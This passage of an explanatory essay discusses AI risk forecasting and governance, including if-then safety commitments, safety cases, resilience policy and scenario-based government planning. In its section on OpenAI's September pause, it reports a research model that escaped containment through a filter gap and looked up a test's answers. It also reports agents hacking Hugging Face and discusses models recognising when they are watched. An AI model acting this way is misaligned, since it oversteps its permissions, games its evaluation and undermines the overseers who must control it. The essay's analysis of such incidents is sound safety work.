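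That number is so large because the score mixes the rare events with thousands of ordinary ones. A more direct check is to look only at the forecasts of 1%. If someone has made 300 of them about unrelated events and none of the events has happened, she has probably been exaggerating, because if the risks were really 1%, there would be only about a 5% chance of that result. So people can sometimes catch a forecaster who inflates small risks. They still can't tell whether accuracy about rare floods or coups carries over to AI, which is the stronger part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection.

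Molly Hickman, then a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts. When Narayanan and Kapoor discuss policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", readers can't tell whether that means one in a thousand or one in a billion. She also argued that changes in a forecast are informative. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, for example, the estimated chance on Metaculus of an invasion before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, when some news outlets were still saying that Russia would not invade.

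The Ukraine example shows that probabilities can be useful for an event without close precedents. But everyone could check that forecast within weeks, and forecasters had earlier wars and troop build-ups to learn from. Hickman's argument works better for the steps that might lead to a catastrophe, such as an AI system carrying out a major cyberattack. People who expect different futures should disagree about those steps too, and events will show whose forecasts were closer. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasting measurable milestones, so the two sides nearly agree on this.

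### Doubt about restrictions

Narayanan and Kapoor say that the risk is unknown, but also that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, which they promise to argue in a later essay. Readers at AI Snake Oil objected that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the risk from AI, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Another reader replied that stopping AI could mean giving up enormous benefits, which people who call for restrictions seem not to consider. That is a fair complaint, but it doesn't show that restrictions make extinction more likely.

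Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipate the objection in a footnote. They say the burden of evidence is unequal because people who want to limit freedom use high estimates to justify doing so. This is a reasonable political principle, and it can support leaving developers alone while the evidence is weak, but a factual claim that restrictions are dangerous still needs its own evidence. The principle is also less one-sided than they suggest, because if a company's product might kill people who never agreed to the risk, those people can ask for a justification too.

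Governments don't always need to settle whose estimate of the extinction risk is right. If a precaution is worth taking when the risk is above 0.01%, the median superforecaster and the median AI expert would both support it. If a complete halt is worthwhile only above 5%, neither would support one. Their disagreement matters for measures whose thresholds fall between their two estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that both medians may be far too high, and they recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. One of their readers asked whether those policies should also do enough good if the risk turns out to be high. That is a harder test, because a policy can be worthwhile at every estimate of the risk and still be much too weak if the highest estimate is right.

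## Frontier AI, from thresholds to general resilience

Experts disagree widely about when AI will transform the world and whether it will cause human extinction. Meanwhile, companies keep developing frontier AI, the most capable systems at any given time. People have proposed three ways to act without settling these disagreements. Companies can promise safety measures that take effect when a specified warning sign appears. Societies can strengthen defences that help against many kinds of harm. Governments can imagine a wide variety of emergencies and check whether they have the staff and legal powers to respond to each.

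### Forecasts decades apart

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts for advanced AI much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

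A larger panel expected a similar milestone much later. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes an April and May 2026 survey about AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the 80% and 25% medians gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039. The median superforecaster's date was 2047.

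The definitions differ, but the cost limit and the need for the panel to agree can hardly explain a twenty-year gap. The panel also answered before METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, studied how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not be surprising. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast. Such a surprise is a good reason to revise the model and to be cautious about trusting the revised version.

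Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative about risk, to avoid helping competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that METR's access depends on Anthropic's cooperation. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter pieces of real research than forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing.

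Forecasters who expected slower progress have also been surprised. A survey asked the expert panel to predict the longest software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

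In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI blogger thezvi concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when the decisive events come later.

### Promises that need no date

An if-then commitment can work whether AI advances quickly or slowly, because the company names a dangerous ability without having to predict when a model will acquire it. Mengesha and colleagues compare the tests for such abilities to tripwires.

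OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI slowed development in August 2026, partly because of this evidence and partly because its agents had hacked Hugging Face in July. The measures included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.

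Somebody still has to name the danger in advance, which nobody could have done for CFCs in 1930. The list of dangers can also become outdated. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the concerns were still theoretical.

### Telling whether a threshold has been crossed

Even a danger that a company has named can be hard to recognise when it arrives. One of Anthropic's thresholds is AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that Anthropic announced in a filing on 10 November that it had met this threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Mythos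 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

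People can disagree about whether a threshold of 2 has been crossed because METR's range is 1.3 to 3. A company that acts as soon as the top of the range passes 2 will sometimes act unnecessarily, while one that waits until the bottom passes 2 will usually act late. If a company's commitment doesn't specify how to handle this uncertainty, the company will decide whether the threshold has been crossed after it knows how each answer would affect it.

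The promised response may also be weak. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in February 2026 makes any slowdown conditional on rivals taking verifiable measures. This is understandable, since a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one, but it means that crossing the threshold may not lead to a slowdown. Mengesha and colleagues add that companies' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one.

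### What stopped training in September

IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* describes how one of OpenAI's research models reached the public internet during training on 20 September 2026, although the company had tried to prevent this. The model's task was to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it wrote code to query other search engines, which failed at first. It guessed that the task came from a public test and searched that test's questions for the answer. It also reached a public chatbot through a gap in the system that filtered requests for web addresses.

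OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused training, evaluation and most other work with its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

OpenAI had named this danger only in broad terms. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies in some cases to models used inside the company, where the risk comes from models getting around oversight. OpenAI also lists loss of control among the risks it assesses, but that term could cover anything from an unauthorised web search to a model that escapes permanently. OpenAI had partly cited a capability threshold in August, but it did not attribute the September pause to one.

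It pointed instead to its *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," it said. Once the model had done so, the argument no longer held, whether or not anyone had predicted a faulty address filter or a chatbot.

This suggests a broader kind of if-then commitment, in which a company promises to stop whenever an assumption behind its safety argument fails. Such a promise covers many unforeseen causes. For example, the assumption that a model has no internet access would clearly fail whether the model stole a password or an engineer plugged in the wrong cable.

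The method can't catch an assumption that nobody realises they are making. OpenAI's wording also suggests that it decided on the wider pause after the incident, so this may not have been an if-then commitment.

A week later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because each new level of AI capability adds complexity that makes them harder to write than safety cases for aviation or nuclear power.

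### Several layers of protection

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It also uses several layers of protection, including containment, monitoring and training models to behave as intended, so that one layer may limit the harm if another fails. IT之家 reports that a central control system can stop a research job's further output within 35 seconds of an order. This works whatever the model is doing, but only if somebody notices in time to give the order.

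The value of extra layers of protection depends on whether they fail for different reasons. If each of four layers misses one dangerous action in ten, and the failures are independent, only one dangerous action in 10,000 gets through. But if 2% of dangerous actions rely on a trick that defeats every layer, at least 200 in 10,000 get through. A model might do this by learning to recognise when people are watching it. Developers can test for common weaknesses, but they can't multiply the failure rates of separate layers and trust the result.

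### A threshold that names no danger

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed thresholds based on general capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level. They would measure that level mainly by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text.

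Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. A perfect predictor would score 1.

A perplexity threshold still relies on a rough forecast that models that predict better are more dangerous, even though it doesn't require anyone to list dangers such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI makes part of that forecast explicit. It has found that models get harder to monitor as they improve, so it proposes that the requirements at the first threshold focus on whether people can still monitor them.

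The measure has serious gaps. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies can't easily compare their scores and that perplexity doesn't capture the gains from letting a model reason step by step. The score also depends on the text, so the same model might have a perplexity of 2 on repetitive computer code and 10 on poetry. OpenAI calculated its published scores from its own internal code, which outsiders can't see. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

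### Spreading defences across society

These commitments concern the few companies that build the most capable models. In "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to strengthen everyone else. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and recommend resilience as the main defence against catastrophe.

They adopt a classification by the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who describe four ways to govern a new technology.

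| Approach | What people do | Main difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Estimate particular harms and limit them in advance | Few harms can be estimated before release |
| Precaution | Restrict a technology before anyone has demonstrated harm | It is hard to know what to restrict |
| Liability | Make whoever caused a harm pay for it | Causes are hard to prove, and lawsuits may deter useful work |
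| Resilience | Improve the ability to absorb harm and recover | Some harms may allow no recovery |

Marchant and Stevens classify resilience as a response after the event, but much of the work has to happen beforehand. A hospital, for example, must buy its generator before the power cut. So Narayanan and Kapoor use "resilience" to mean something close to what other writers call preparedness.

Many resilience measures are called "no regret" policies because they should help whatever happens with AI. Some protect institutions such as the free press. Others build knowledge and skill, for instance by funding research on AI's risks and hiring technical experts into government. The rest include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report harmful incidents. People can support most of these measures whether they expect superintelligence next year or never.

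Even "no regret" measures cost money. A government that spends it on AI literacy can't spend it on hospital computers, and may regret the choice. Some of the measures also need a forecast, since Narayanan and Kapoor include defences against AI risks that people have already identified.

Other measures, including competition between companies and open release of AI models, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these cautiously while getting better at changing course. That works for competition policy, which a government can revise, but works badly for a model whose weights, the numbers that make it run, anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor note that nobody can control how such a model spreads afterwards, so releasing one is an irreversible decision of the kind that calls for the most care.

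### The case against restricting models

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose *nonproliferation*, or limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or bans on open models. They expect such limits to fail or become ever more intrusive, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. Nonproliferation also relies on a single barrier. If someone steals a model or finds a cheap way to train one, a society that has prepared no other defences is exposed.

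The journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but not their view of the risks. He argued that AI's dangers are unusual because new abilities can surprise even its developers, and that these dangers may justify extraordinary government action. In a reply published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary if it restricts people before they have demonstrably caused harm, falls on companies that did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. They don't rule such measures out, but they want stronger justification for measures with more of these features.

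They contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium. Controlling that material has taken treaties, inspections and sometimes military force. They argue that AI has no comparable bottleneck and that open models are only months behind the best closed ones.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done little to build resilience, even where people on both sides agree. Building it requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and local authorities to act. They say American government is bad at this, which makes it tempting for a president to give orders to a few companies instead.

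This is a serious problem for their own proposal. Even if resilience would work better than restrictions when governments do it well, it may not work better with the governments people have. Restrictions also need competent enforcement, but a government that restricts a handful of companies has far fewer organisations to supervise than one that protects every hospital.

### Cybersecurity as the test case

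Kapoor and Narayanan rely heavily on the history of cybersecurity. Computer worms once caused billions of dollars of damage, and societies responded mainly with better software, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers. Automated tools have long searched for flaws on a scale no person could match. They are free to download, and defenders now rely on them.

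This history also shows that resilience can fail even when a defence exists. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Many organisations still hadn't installed it two months later, when the WannaCry worm used the flaw to disrupt about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. A British security researcher halted the worm within hours, partly by luck, by registering a web address he had found in its code.

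Better tools for finding flaws do little for organisations that are slow to repair them. Suppose a tool finds 300 flaws a month in a set of programs, and the maintainers can fix 100. The backlog grows by 2,400 a year, and attackers with a similar tool can look for the same flaws. Funding maintainers and hospital technicians would then probably do more good than improving the tool.

Quick repairs are also risky. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. Many organisations had bought the same protection, so a defence that seemed spread across society had a single point of failure.

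The attack on Hugging Face, two months after Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, weakens their comparison with older tools. When a program searches for flaws, a person still decides whether and how to attack. OpenAI's agents carried out an attack on their own initiative, against a company with far more technical expertise than most schools or hospitals. Defenders can use agents too, but an attacker needs only one weak point that they failed to protect.

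Kapoor and Narayanan say that restrictions might gain only a few months, but a few months can be valuable. Suppose a hospital needs six months to repair the flaws that a new model can find. If everyone gets the model on the same day, the hospital is exposed for six months. If defenders get it four months early and use the time, the hospital is exposed for only two. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders more time. The delay helps little if nobody makes the repairs, so the case for a short restriction depends on the investment in resilience that they recommend.

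### Harms that resilience cannot absorb

Hospitals and power grids take years to strengthen. If Lifland and colleagues are right in their forecasts, AI that can replace human researchers could arrive before most of this work is done. They want an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make such systems safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor have less reason to hurry because they expect organisations to take decades to adopt AI fully, and they reject scenarios in which AI suddenly becomes vastly more powerful. So their preference for resilience depends partly on a forecast. They acknowledge in their reply to Thompson that attackers don't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI. Slow adoption may protect people's jobs for a while, but it could leave defenders behind attackers.

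Critics also object that societies can't recover from some harms. Bostrom's point about existential risks applies equally to an AI system that takes permanent control. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing what they see as the median outcome, which leaves room for worse ones. They answer that restrictions might increase the danger by concentrating power and making safety depend on one barrier. That concern is fair, but it doesn't show that resilience would help after people had lost control.

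In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse suggest that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. More capable AI might then help solve many of the resulting problems, so working on all of them now could waste effort. But some decisions may come before that help is available, and some will be hard to reverse. For example, a small group might use AI to seize power, and whoever controls the best systems by then may not want them to help anyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend starting work on such problems early.

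Their test is useful even to someone who doubts their timetable. A government can postpone a decision about retraining workers, or correct it later at some cost, but a country may be unable to restore democracy after a coup. Choosing which problems to work on early still requires forecasting what could become irreversible, but not exactly when.

### Planning by capability

Governments often rank dangers by likelihood and severity and then prepare for those at the top, as Britain did with influenza. Britain's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, or with less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of occurring in a year. Mengesha and colleagues argue that these limits exclude the sort of AI emergency that nobody can forecast well. They propose that planning start instead with what a government should be able to do.

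Their approach draws on *robust decision making*, a method developed at the research institute RAND in the early 2000s. People using it look for a plan that does acceptably well in many possible futures, rather than the one that works best in the most likely future. An example with invented scores shows the difference.

| Plan | Top-expert AI arrives before 2028 | It arrives decades later |
|---|---|---|
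| Prepare only for sudden change | 60 | 10 |
| Prepare only for gradual change | 0 | 80 |
| Prepare partly for both | 45 | 65 |

The mixed plan isn't the best in either future, but it falls only 15 points short of the best in each, while the other plans can fall short by 60 or 70. It has the highest expected value whenever the chance of early arrival is between 25% and about 79%. That includes the whole range of 35% to 65% that Lifland and colleagues give, so they could agree on the plan without agreeing on a number. But someone who gives early arrival a 5% chance would do better to prepare only for gradual change, which has an expected value of 76 points, compared with 64 for the mixed plan.

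Mengesha and colleagues apply this way of thinking to four kinds of emergency: loss of control over AI, extreme concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks, and AI-enabled cyberattacks. They choose scenarios for variety, regardless of how likely each is. For each kind of emergency, they pick three yes-or-no questions, such as whether somebody intends the harm and whether AI acts without human approval, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. This produces 28 scenarios in total.

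They then list 65 capabilities that a government might need, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing AI models that are already in use. For every scenario, a rater asks whether the capability would meet a need, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. The rater also scores the capability from 1 to 3 for effectiveness and, separately, for harmful side effects.

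Imagining a single case can reveal a gap in preparedness, even if officials don't know how likely that case is. For example, they can ask today who would detect an unreleased model that had copied itself onto rented computers, which agency would take charge, and whether that agency could legally order the computers' owner to shut the model down.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues have tried the method only on a small scale. They rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves instead of using a large panel of experts. They say they treat the results as tentative.

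In the pilot, a competent government could improvise only one of the 13 capabilities. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of them at once, with no substitute for any. A government with an independent 90% chance of getting each of 12 such capabilities right has only about a 28% chance of getting them all right. Half-finished preparations may therefore have much less than half the value of finished ones. Existing institutions seemed better able to cope with biological attacks and cyberattacks.

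Mengesha and colleagues ranked the capabilities under several decision rules. One counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without serious side effects, and another considers only the worst scenarios. Most rules gave nearly the same ranking, with the ability to mobilise institutions and act jointly with other countries near the top. This is the most hopeful result because, if it holds up, a government could start work on these priorities before deciding how cautious to be.

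The rules agree partly because most of them require only that a capability be at least moderately effective, so a capability that passes one rule has a good chance of passing another. The exception counts only capabilities that would decisively change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, containing models already in use came first, counting in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions counted in 4%. A government that fears a few extreme crises might therefore need different priorities from one that wants to be moderately useful in most crises.

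Mengesha and colleagues' cheapest recommendation is for governments to decide in advance which institution would lead in each kind of crisis, and to check which AI companies and foreign regulators it could call on. This advice doesn't depend much on the rankings. New reporting rules make it more urgent, because a company's report of a dangerous incident is of little use if it goes to an office that can't act on it.

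### Forecasts hidden in a list of scenarios

A government that refuses to rank dangers by likelihood can still favour one kind by including more examples of it in its plans. In the 2000s the United States based a national list of emergency capabilities on 15 planning scenarios. Twelve concerned terrorism, and the others were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. If planners count every scenario equally, a capability that helps only against terrorism is useful in 80% of them, compared with 20% for one that helps only in natural disasters. The planners would then choose much the same capabilities as if they had forecast that four out of five disasters would be terrorist attacks.

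Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid this by declaring their yes-or-no questions before they collect scenarios, so that critics can see what they varied. Some bias remains, because when several scenarios fitted the same combination of answers, they preferred a more severe one. They also acknowledge that most of their scenarios suit fast AI progress better than slow progress. A researcher who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly ask for more scenarios about gradual harms, such as the weakening of the press.

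Adding weights for likelihood would bring back the forecasts that the method is meant to avoid. Planners could instead compare the rankings from several lists, including one written by people who expect slow change, and start with the capabilities that rank highly on all of them. They would also have to keep the lists up to date. The American scenarios kept shaping the country's list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.
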